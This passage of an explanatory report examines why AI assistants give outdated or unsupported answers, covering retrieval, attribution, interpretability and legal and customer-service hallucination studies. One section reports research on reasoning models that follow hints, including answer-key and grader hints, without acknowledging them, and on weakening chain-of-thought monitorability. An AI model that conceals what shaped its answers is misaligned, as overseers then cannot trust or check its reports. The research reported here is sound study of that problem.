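However, knowing the date does not update the facts a model learned in training. Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if the date were before the outcome it had to predict. Its claims to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed. The instruction affected what the model said about its knowledge without removing that knowledge. Similarly, the current date would help the airline's assistant count the days since May 20, but would not change the 90-day rule in its weights to 30 days.

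### Timestamps and expiry dates

Operators can also make the search prefer newer documents. Ouyang and colleagues tried this by lowering the ranking of documents as they aged. The share of questions with an outdated document in the top five results fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current one also fell, from 87% to 70%. This trade-off is hard to avoid when the search uses age to judge validity, because a baggage rule from 2019 may still be in force after a refund rule from January has been replaced.

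The order of the passages also affects the error rate, and the better order depends on the model. With one current and one outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B was wrong 6% of the time when the newer passage came first and 14% when it came last. Qwen 2.5 7B was wrong 34% of the time with the newer passage first and 9% with it last. An operator therefore has to retest the order whenever it changes models.

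An expiry date is more precise than a preference for recent documents. The airline could store start and end dates with each rule and filter out expired rules before the search ranks anything. Ouyang and colleagues did not test this, and it depends on staff entering the dates correctly, but it would prevent the search from returning the 90-day page to a customer buying a ticket in June.

Deleting the old page could cause a different error. If tickets keep the terms that applied when the customer bought them, a ticket from early March is still refundable in the first days of June. The service should then select the rule by the date of purchase rather than today's date. Arizona's older deadline could also apply again, because the five calendar days come from a temporary law for the elections of 2024 to 2026. A search that always prefers the newest document would then return the wrong deadline.

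### Retraining and editing the weights

Developers can update the weights by training the model further on newer text. OLMo 2's pretraining had two stages, and the second used a smaller, more carefully chosen collection. According to van Adrichem and colleagues, the year implied by the 1B model's verbs moved from 2021 to 2023 between the stages, so later training can shift even this deeply learned association. Developers could also repeat the current version of a document until it outweighs the old ones, as the Pile's three copies of Wikipedia suggest.

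The main risk of further training is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages knowledge or abilities the model already had. Pęzik and colleagues cite this risk and the cost of retraining large models as reasons developers rarely make major updates between releases.

Short training on altered text may also change a model less than it seems to. When van Adrichem and colleagues shifted the years in OLMo 2's post-training examples, the model's direct answers about the current year came within a year of the target. Its verb tenses matched the target only when the target was fairly close to the original year. With a target of 2005, the model gave the year as 2005 but used verb tenses as if it were 2020.

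Knowledge editing changes selected facts in a model without general retraining. The researchers used one method, ROME, to change the single fact of what year it is, and another, MEMIT, to change many links between years and verb tenses. After the ROME edit, the model gave the year as 2017 when asked, but its verb tenses still implied 2022. After the MEMIT edit, its verb tenses implied 2017, but it still gave the year as 2022.

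An edited refund rule could fail in the same way. The assistant might correctly say "30 days" when a customer asks how long the refund window is, yet tell another customer that a ticket bought 60 days ago is still refundable. A test that only asks for the rule would miss this error, so the airline would have to test the assistant with many indirect questions after each edit. Editing also requires access to the model's weights, which companies usually don't have when they use a proprietary model through its developer's interface.

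## Untraceable processing

When the airline's engineer finds "90 days" in the June log, the right repair depends on where the answer came from. Editing the weights won't help if the search returned an old page. Three gaps can keep the engineer from finding out:

- Provenance: nobody knows which training documents shaped the answer.
- Computation: nobody knows which steps inside the network turned the context into the answer.
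- Records: the service did not keep the instructions, the retrieved documents or the model version that it used.

The airline can close only the gap in records by itself, because its own software handles the instructions and documents. Tracing training data requires access that developers of proprietary models rarely give, and researchers are still working out how to trace computation.

### Estimating the influence of training documents

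To prove that a training document shaped an answer, a developer would have to remove the document, retrain the model and see whether the answer changed. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that exact results require this retraining, which takes a lot of computing even for small research models. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, this kind of check took about 5,700 hours of graphics-processor time.

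Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a training text $z$ and an answer $z'$, the score is:

$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(\theta^*, z')^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(\theta^*, z)$$

- $\theta^*$ stands for the model's final weights.
- $L$ is the loss, which is low when the model gives a text a high probability.
- $\nabla L$, the gradient, lists how much the loss on a text would change with a small change in each weight.
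- $H$ is a matrix that describes how the gradients themselves change as the weights change. Its inverse corrects for weights to which the loss is especially sensitive.

If the two gradients point in a similar direction, training on $z$ also makes $z'$ more likely. A high score predicts that the answer would become less likely if the developer removed $z$ and retrained.

The matrix $H$ has a row and a column for every weight, so it would have $10^{18}$ entries for a model with a billion weights, and researchers use approximations instead. The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. Finally, the formula applies to one document at a time. If 200 web pages mention the airline's old rule, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though the model learned the rule from them together.

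Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied an influence method to a model with 8 billion weights and its full training set of 365 million passages. The method was worse than BM25, a standard keyword search, at finding passages that stated a given fact, but better at finding passages that influenced the model's answer. They measured influence by training the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recording how much more likely the right answer became. Many of the influential passages did not state the fact but reinforced general expectations about common names or types of relation.

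The airline's own page with its 90-day rule may therefore have contributed less to the answer than hundreds of pages about other airlines with similar rules. However, the mismatch between the texts that state a fact and the texts that influence the model was smaller in larger models.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions by retraining. They trained a small model on Wikipedia and identified facts it had learned, such as which city is a country's capital. They then removed every sentence that mentioned both names in such a fact, and sentences that mentioned only one unless that name was very common. A second model, trained on the remaining text, did not learn 261 of the facts. The removed sentences had evidently mattered for these facts, so a good influence method should rank those sentences highly.

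At most 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both names. That is far better than chance in a pool of more than five million sentences, but it is a poor basis for naming a source. With one of the three methods tested, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the names. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

According to the published figures, the first model had learned approximately 660 of the facts that Wikipedia supported well, and the second model still had roughly 400 of them after the removal. The second model may have inferred them from related text, or the filter may have missed other names for the same places. Either way, a fact may not be traceable to a single document.

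These were small models of an old design, and the results may differ for larger ones. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites recent findings that influence scores can correspond only weakly to what happens when researchers change the training data. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) calls finding the most influential training data "a fundamental open problem". Its method adjusts the model slightly on the generated answer, then measures which training texts become easier or harder for the model to predict.

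### Matching an answer to training text

A simpler approach is to look for the answer's own words in the training data. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops the open OLMo models, built a tool that does this while the user waits. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it searches all 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, on which one of these models trained:

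1. The tool finds the longest stretches of the reply that appear word for word in the training data. A stretch cannot continue past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches. To find them, it multiplies the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, which gives long stretches with rare words the lowest scores. For a reply of 450 tokens, it keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
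4. It merges overlapping stretches, and snippets that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their words match the user's question and the reply.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average reply. It is this fast because it uses an index of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. The tool finds where a stretch of the reply would fall in this order, and the longest match must start at one of the two neighbouring entries.

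In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool highlighted these words and listed training documents that contained them, usually with the address of the original web page. A user can then read the page and decide whether to trust it.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output or citations for it. Thousands of pages may contain the same sentence, and the output may not depend on any one of them. Chang's team also found that passages with quite different wording can have more influence than one that states the fact.

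A match can also cover only part of a claim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, shows the matches for a short biography of the singer Celine Dion. One match ends with "when she won the 1988" and the next starts with "Eurovision Song Contest". The two halves may come from different documents, so a reader cannot assume that any matched document says Dion won the contest that year.

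Finding no match is just as inconclusive, because a model can paraphrase its sources. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with deliberately renamed variables and functions. Each new name interrupted the match, and on excerpts longer than 15 tokens, the tool performed far worse than a method designed to tolerate such changes.

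A developer that has a model's full training data could offer this kind of search for that model, but an airline that rents a proprietary model cannot add it.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Even a complete list of influential documents would not explain how the network used them. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced why Claude 3.5 Haiku declines some questions, also traced how it adds 36 and 59. Two paths through the network ran in parallel:

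- One path estimated the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other path worked out only the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The researchers traced the answer again within this longer conversation and found the same features as before.

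The explanation is correct arithmetic, but it is not faithful because it describes a different procedure from the one that produced 95. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add as training adjusted its weights until the sums came out right, and separately learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text.

The model also uses its addition features outside explicit sums. The same 6-plus-9 feature was active when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose numbering implies a starting point of 1959. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

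### Progress in tracing computation

Experiments like this one are better evidence than the model's own explanation because they change a suspected cause and observe the effect. In another case, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Tracing suggested that it first identified Texas and then its capital, while also using a more direct shortcut. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

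Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that lets operators produce such traces themselves for popular open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. However, traces in the original study often gave little insight, and they relied on an approximate substitute network with 30 million features.

A single neuron in a language model typically does several seemingly unrelated jobs, so Lindsey and colleagues used a substitute whose features often stand for one recognisable concept each. This makes a trace easier to read.

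But the features miss some of the real network's activity, and the traces do not explain why the attention layers move the information they do. An engineer who knows what each feature responds to may therefore still not know why the assistant said "90 days".

### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but this text may not show an operator everything that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints into multiple-choice questions and checked whether the reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

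*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six types of hint. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong answer, chosen at random. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged that it depended on the hint. A second method searched for telltale words such as "professor", and three other models judged the replies that contained none.

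| What the hint told the model | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
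| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth hint only moved the suggested answer to the first position, so it left no text to acknowledge.

Claude judged that the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases overall, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. The overall rate under the second method was 82.6%. The two methods differed most on the professor hint, probably because a model can mention the professor and still present its conclusion as the result of its own analysis.

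The lowest rate in the table may be too low. Moving the suggested answer to the first position, with no added text, switched 186 answers, so some of the 650 switches in the first row may have happened by chance. In those cases the model had no influence to acknowledge.

DeepSeek-R1's measured acknowledgment rate depends heavily on study design. It was 39% in the Anthropic study, 75% in Young's, and 59% in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), which found a rate of 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, and the judges applied different criteria. These percentages do not measure a fixed property of the model, but every study found many cases in which the reasoning left out something that had changed the answer.

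Customers usually see even less, because many services hide the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for hint-related words in 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer suggested by a hint. In 55.4% of these cases, the words appeared in the reasoning but not in the visible answer. They appeared in both in 32.4% and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned a hint in its visible answers, although its reasoning did so in 93% of cases. The true gap may be smaller, because a long chain of thought is more likely to contain a word like "source" or "pattern" by accident.

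A customer who writes "your colleague already promised me 60 days" gives the airline's assistant a similar hint. The assistant might accept the claim and present 60 days as the airline's policy. An operator that logs the assistant's reasoning has a good chance of finding the real cause there, but the customer's claim may have influenced the answer even if the reasoning never mentions the colleague.

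Written reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with better pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that later training can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a blog post by draganover (2026), collects outside evidence for the link between better pretraining and unwritten reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected by the UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release.

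### Records and silent model changes

The airline can avoid much of this uncertainty by logging the system prompt, the retrieved passages and their order, the model's version and settings, the date given to the model, any written reasoning the provider supplies and the result of any output check.

With this record, the engineer can see whether the old policy page was in the context when the assistant said "90 days". If it was, the engineer can remove the page and run the question again several times. If the answer changes to "30 days", the old page was very likely the cause. The same kind of test is expensive for training documents because it requires retraining the model, but here it costs a few cents. It also gives better evidence than a citation in the reply, because the model may cite a passage it did not use.

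The rerun is reliable only if the model hasn't changed, and an operator using a provider's model can't be sure it hasn't. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains that providers update weights, safety policies and the software that runs the model without changing the address that customers' programs call. Even a dated version name may not guarantee that nothing has changed. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) asks whether a service still labelled "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" has the same configuration as when someone last tested it, even if the provider considers it the same model.

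*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) measured how often such changes happen. The researchers monitored 189 model services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. Each time, they requested a single token and the model's token probabilities. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests that something has changed, even if the replies look the same. The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 7 providers, and 34 of them affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable. Two providers declined to give details when the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, and one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

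These changes are suspected, and some may have had no effect customers would notice. But they weaken published safety tests, since the model a company documented may not be the one its customers use, as *Silent Updates* (2026) points out. They can also harm research. Young lists a possible update to DeepSeek-R1 among the reasons its results differed from Anthropic's.

An operator can look for changes by asking the same test questions at regular intervals. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of drift between version $t$ of a service and the next:

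$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ gives for request $x$, such as answering, declining or passing the question to staff, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of requests. If the airline has 500 test questions and the new version declines 20 that the old one answered, the drift is 4%. Someone then has to read those 20, because the new version may be right to decline. Since replies are partly random, the airline should also compare two runs of the same version to estimate how much drift is due to chance.

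This measure misses the error that the airline fears most. If the assistant switches from "30 days" to "90 days", the measured drift is zero because both responses count as answering. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring the answers for correctness too. *Test Before You Deploy* also suggests automatically blocking a new version until it passes the operator's tests, which works only when the operator decides when to switch. To rule out silent changes entirely, the airline would have to run a downloaded model on machines it controls.

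### The argument from opacity

Some researchers treat tracing as a condition of trust. Berdoz and colleagues, for example, call interpretability "an essential requirement for accountable AI systems". A strong version of this view holds that opaque processing makes a model's answers impossible to verify:

1. A fluent, confident answer reads the same whether it is true or false, so nobody can verify it from the text alone.
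2. To verify it, a person must therefore know which documents and which reasoning produced it.
3. Nobody can establish these for a language model's answer.
4. So nobody can verify the answer.

The first premise is sound, as the invented 60-day rule shows. The third premise is largely true of training documents and computation, but it is not true of retrieved documents if the service keeps records.

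The second premise is the weak point, because people often verify a claim by checking it against the facts, without knowing its origin. An airline employee who tells a customer that the window is 30 days may not remember where they learned it and cannot describe what happened in their brain, but the customer can still check the policy page. Likewise, anyone can confirm with a pencil that 36 plus 59 is 95, even though the model's account of its method was wrong.

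This reply works well for a refund window published on a public page, but it does not help a customer who cannot reach any source. If the rule for a special fare appears only in a staff manual, only the airline can check the answer, even though the customer has to rely on it.

There may also be too many claims to check. Suppose the assistant sends 10,000 replies a day with three factual claims each, and a person needs one minute to check a claim. Checking everything would take 500 hours per day. The airline can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample, but this does not identify which unchecked replies are wrong, and an unannounced update can make the estimate obsolete. An operator that relies on sampling therefore needs to know which version produced the sample.

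Judgements are the hardest case because they may have no reference answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model which one other symptom a doctor should ask about in a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain. The model suggested visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. No answer key lists the best question for this patient, but a doctor can judge the suggestion on its medical merits without relying on what happened inside the model.

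Tracing adds information about how the model might behave with other patients. Features for preeclampsia were active although the prompt did not contain the word. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model's output changed to a question about decreased appetite, which fits the gallbladder and bile duct problems among its other candidate diagnoses. This is some evidence that the model would respond sensibly to similar symptoms.

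In another of their cases, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. The researchers considered this an excellent question. But the symptoms in the prompt gave only weak support to one of the conditions behind it, a blocked or narrowed heart artery, and the trace did not clearly show why the model had considered that condition. A doctor could use the question for this patient, but the trace gives little reason to expect equally good questions for other patients.

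## Answering from retrieved documents

An airline cannot control a proprietary model's training data, but with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) it can choose the documents its assistant answers from. The reply can still be wrong if the service fails to find the right passage or the model misreads it.

### From a policy page to a reply

Before any customer types a question, software splits the airline's documents into passages, often of a few hundred words, because whole documents make the search less precise and fill the context with irrelevant text. A bad split can separate a rule from its condition. If one passage ends with the heading "Sale tickets" and the next begins with "No refunds after purchase", the second seems to apply to every ticket.

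The software then builds an index. A keyword index lists the passages that contain each word. A vector index stores an embedding of each passage, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An index becomes unreliable when it is out of date or includes bad documents. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a support assistant whose index labels every document with its product, language region and date, and restricts each search to the latest snapshot. If bad content got into the index, the system could answer questions from a pool of content known to be safe instead of waiting hours for a rebuild.

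Many services rewrite the customer's question before searching. "And if I cancel the return?" is a poor search query, so a model might expand it to "refund rules for cancelling the return half of a ticket to Oslo". The rewritten query can also lose information. If the customer mentioned a sale ticket ten messages earlier and the new query leaves that out, the search will return the ordinary refund rules.

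The search itself usually combines two methods. The keyword method BM25 favours passages that contain the query's words, especially rare ones. It is good at finding an exact fare code but may miss a page about "reimbursement" when the customer asked for "money back". Vector search handles such synonyms better. It compares the embedding of the query, $q$, with that of each passage, $d$, typically by the cosine of the angle between them:

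$$\text{sim}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

A value near 1 means the texts are closely related, but a related passage may not answer the question. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked a legal research tool about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases. The tool relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term that sounds similar.

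Next, a reranking model processes the question together with each of the best candidates and reorders the candidates. This is usually more accurate than comparing embeddings but much slower. In a document search system for telecom engineers, *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Efficient Cloud Knowledge Base Search* (2026) measured about 8 milliseconds for vector search, 12 for keyword search and 380 for reranking. Generating the answer took about 1.3 seconds. A reranker can push the right passage too far down the list, and it cannot recover one that the search never returned.

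The service puts the top few passages into the context with the question and the operator's instructions. If it includes too few, it may leave out an exception to a rule. If it includes too many, the model may overlook the important one, particularly if it is in the middle of a long context. The model then generates the reply, and may misread a passage or rely on knowledge from its training instead.

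### Agents that search repeatedly

In an agent, the model controls when to search and can search again, rather than following this fixed sequence. If a search for "refund window" returns only pages about baggage, the agent can try "cancellation policy". If the first search finds the right passage for 90% of questions and a second finds it for half of the rest, the two searches together find it for 95%.

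*SoK* (2026), a review of agents that use retrieval, explains that a hallucinated claim from an early step can also enter the context for later searches and reasoning. An agent that wrongly concludes that a customer has a business fare will look up the business rules, and may then report them accurately even though they don't apply to that customer. If an answer depends on three steps and each is right 95% of the time, all three are right only about 86% of the time.

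LinkedIn's tests showed no clear benefit from letting the model control the search. Wang and colleagues ran 100 support interactions several times each and used a second model to judge the replies. A reply counted as hallucinated if any factual claim in it lacked support in the retrieved articles. The hallucination rate was 5.3% for a fixed sequence of steps, and 4.8% and 6.2% for two simple agents. With only 100 interactions, these differences could easily be due to chance.

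### How the steps combine

Suppose the search finds the right passage for 90% of questions, and the model reads it correctly 95% of the time. The share of answers that are correct and supported is then:

$$0.90 \times 0.95 = 0.855$$

For another 4.5% of questions, the model has the passage but misreads it. For the remaining 10%, it does not have the passage, and the result depends on whether the service declines to answer.

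Commercial products differ greatly in how often they answer when retrieval is weak. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested three of them with "canary" questions, which probe gaps in the available documents. In 54 trials with weak retrieval, the Gemini system answered 53 times, OpenAI's 12 times and CustomGPT.ai's 9 times. The table applies these rates to the 10% of questions for which the search fails.

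| System | Correct and supported | Misread passage | Answered without the passage | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 85.5% | 4.5% | 9.8% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI | 85.5% | 4.5% | 2.2% | 7.8% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 85.5% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 8.3% |

Some answers in the fourth column would be true, but the airline would have no document to support them.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* concludes that the risk in these products comes mainly from how they are set to respond when the evidence is thin, rather than from how they generate text. Results on the questions other than the canaries support this, since CustomGPT.ai gave 64 wrong answers out of 3,000 and Gemini gave 70, or just over 2% each. But legal research tools make many more errors even when they have relevant documents.

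### The Stanford study of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested three products that lawyers pay for. Among vendors of such tools, LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Casetext had announced that its assistant "does not make up facts".

The researchers prepared 202 questions and registered them publicly before the tests, so they couldn't pick questions that the tools were known to fail. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice. Seventy concerned law that had changed or differed between courts, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The team submitted the questions between March and May 2024 and graded the replies by hand.

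A reply counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. To check the grading, another person independently labelled 48 replies and agreed with the original label on 85% of them.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
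| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 45% |

The last column, calculated from the others, matters because all three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which answered the same questions without documents, but two of them also answered fewer questions. When Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI did answer, their replies were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Much of their apparent advantage therefore came from not answering. Westlaw's replies were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they contained more claims that could be wrong.

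The tools listed the documents they retrieved, and the researchers used these lists to find likely causes of the errors. The percentages in the next table are shares of each tool's hallucinated replies, and a reply can have more than one cause.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
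| The model made an error of reasoning or fact | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted the user's mistaken premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search would probably have helped Lexis+ AI most. Westlaw's tool often retrieved relevant documents but drew the wrong conclusion from them. For instance, it reported that a court had recognised users' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, when the court was only describing an announcement by the game's maker.

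Finding the right source can require legal reasoning. One bar exam question asked whether an airline could get a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash dismissed. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, because the question used that phrase. The answer depended on the law of negligence, which a lawyer would have recognised before searching.

### The vendors' objections

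Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw and also sells Ask Practical Law AI. According to *AI on Trial*, the company objected that Ask Practical Law AI searches only practical guides and was designed to decline other questions. This explains many of the incomplete replies, but it is a poor defence of the hallucinated ones, since the tool should have declined those questions too.

The company recommended testing Westlaw's tool instead. According to Magesh and colleagues, the company had refused three requests for access to that tool and granted access only after they released their first results. They then added it to the study, and it had the highest hallucination rate of the three tools.

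Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers ask, and that the study included types of question it rarely or never sees. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that they chose hard questions and did not estimate the average error rate in legal practice, so higher accuracy in everyday use is plausible. But unusual questions do not explain the results well, because the tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise and less accurate on the kinds that lawyers ask in their work.

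LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024) said that the company had since released a new version of the product and had promised only that its linked citations were real. That promise is much narrower than "hallucination-free" suggests. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it linked to a real case that a different judge had decided.

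### Later tests of legal tools

The products in the Stanford study have changed since 2024, and newer tests give better results, though for different tools. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three legal research systems and ChatGPT with a group of lawyers on 200 questions about US law. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four products scored within four points of one another. Alexi, which makes one of the products, reports that its product was 80% accurate, compared with 71% for the lawyers.

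The lawyers' score shows that lawyers, the alternative to these tools, also make mistakes. However, the test did not include Lexis+ AI or Westlaw, so it does not show whether they have improved.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) examined eight systems on two collections of legal text, one of them the EU's data protection regulation. The most reliable system paired plain BM25 keyword search with GPT-5. Systems built on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, hallucinated in nearly half of their replies at worst. The choice of language model therefore seems to matter a great deal, and a simple search can be good enough when that model is strong.

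Most of the hallucinated replies contained an isolated unsupported claim in an otherwise supported answer. Such a reply is better than a wholly invented one, but its error is harder for a reader to notice. Questions written as if by non-experts were especially difficult. This matters for an airline, because few of its customers know the terms its policies use.

### Web search in longer conversations

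*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compares each of two models with and without web search, a comparison the legal studies do not make with retrieval. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. After each reply, another model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, for three rounds in total.

The model under test is instructed to cite a source for every factual claim. In the first three subjects, an automatic judge takes five claims from each reply and looks up the cited sources, including full PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source does not exist or does not support it. For programming, the whole reply counts as hallucinated if its code installs, imports or calls something that does not exist.

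| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | With web search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Web search halved the average rate for Claude and cut it by 29% for GPT-5.2. It made the largest difference for research and medicine, where the models did worst without it. The rate rose slightly in two of the eight comparisons.

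These percentages also count true claims with the wrong source, so they don't show that 30% of what Claude wrote was false. The questions also cover obscure details. The judge agreed with human graders 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while two humans agreed with each other 93% of the time. The judge's errors could explain a difference of a few points, but are unlikely to explain the drop from 84% to 30%.

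Search was much better at preventing invented references than at ensuring that sources supported the details. On research questions, search reduced the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's still went beyond what their source supported. One reason is that the models could not open PDF files from the search results, so they often cited papers they had not read in full.

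In subjects that required citations, the hallucination rate rose as conversations went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply came up again later, because the model's earlier replies remain in the context. If an airline's assistant gives the wrong refund window at the start of a chat, that error may still affect its next answer, even after a fresh search. In programming, the rate fell, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower.

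Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones probably do better. Without search or extra reasoning, the average rate fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2.

### Results from customer service and finance

Wang and colleagues report that LinkedIn's complete support assistant hallucinated in less than 0.1% of replies, compared with about 5% for the simpler systems in the same test. It also answered every part of the question in 87.8% of cases, compared with 78.7% for the fixed sequence. They attribute the improvement to rules that make the model combine information from the retrieved articles and suppress its parametric knowledge when such articles exist.

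The direction of this result is believable, but the exact figure is not very informative. The test used only 100 interactions, and in a separate check the automatic evaluation matched human labels 87% of the time, which is too low to reliably measure an error rate of one in a thousand.

LinkedIn also ran a two-week trial that randomly assigned about 70,000 real users with product or technical questions to the old assistant or the new one. The share of conversations resolved without a human agent rose from 33.7% to 42.7%. The old assistant already used retrieval, so the trial measures the effect of a better system rather than of retrieval itself. LinkedIn did not report a hallucination rate for the trial, and the conversations counted as resolved may include some where the customer accepted a wrong answer and left.

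A field test of a Korean financial assistant found many more errors. As *K-FinHallu* (2026) reports, human assessors read 2,265 of its replies and flagged 960. The flags covered several kinds of problem, including outdated documents and answers that needed trimming. Experts then inspected 434 of the flagged replies and confirmed hallucinations in 224, or 51.6%. If the same share applies to all flagged replies, the overall rate is:

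$$\frac{960 \times 0.516}{2265} \approx 21.9\%$$

This extrapolation assumes that the inspected replies were typical of the flagged ones and that the assessors missed no hallucinations in the rest. The confirmed cases alone amount to about 10% of all replies. At least 22 of these cases involved a wrong number, which is also the most likely error in an answer about refund windows.

LinkedIn's figure and the Korean one probably differ because both the services and the tests were different. LinkedIn's judge compared replies with the retrieved articles in a simulation, while the Korean experts examined replies from a deployed system, which is closer to what customers experience.

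### Why errors remain

When the right passage is missing, a model may still answer from what it has. LinkedIn's assistant is supposed to decline instead, which leaves the customer without an answer. Wang and colleagues call this limit a "retrieval ceiling" because better instructions cannot supply an article that nobody has written or that the search does not find.

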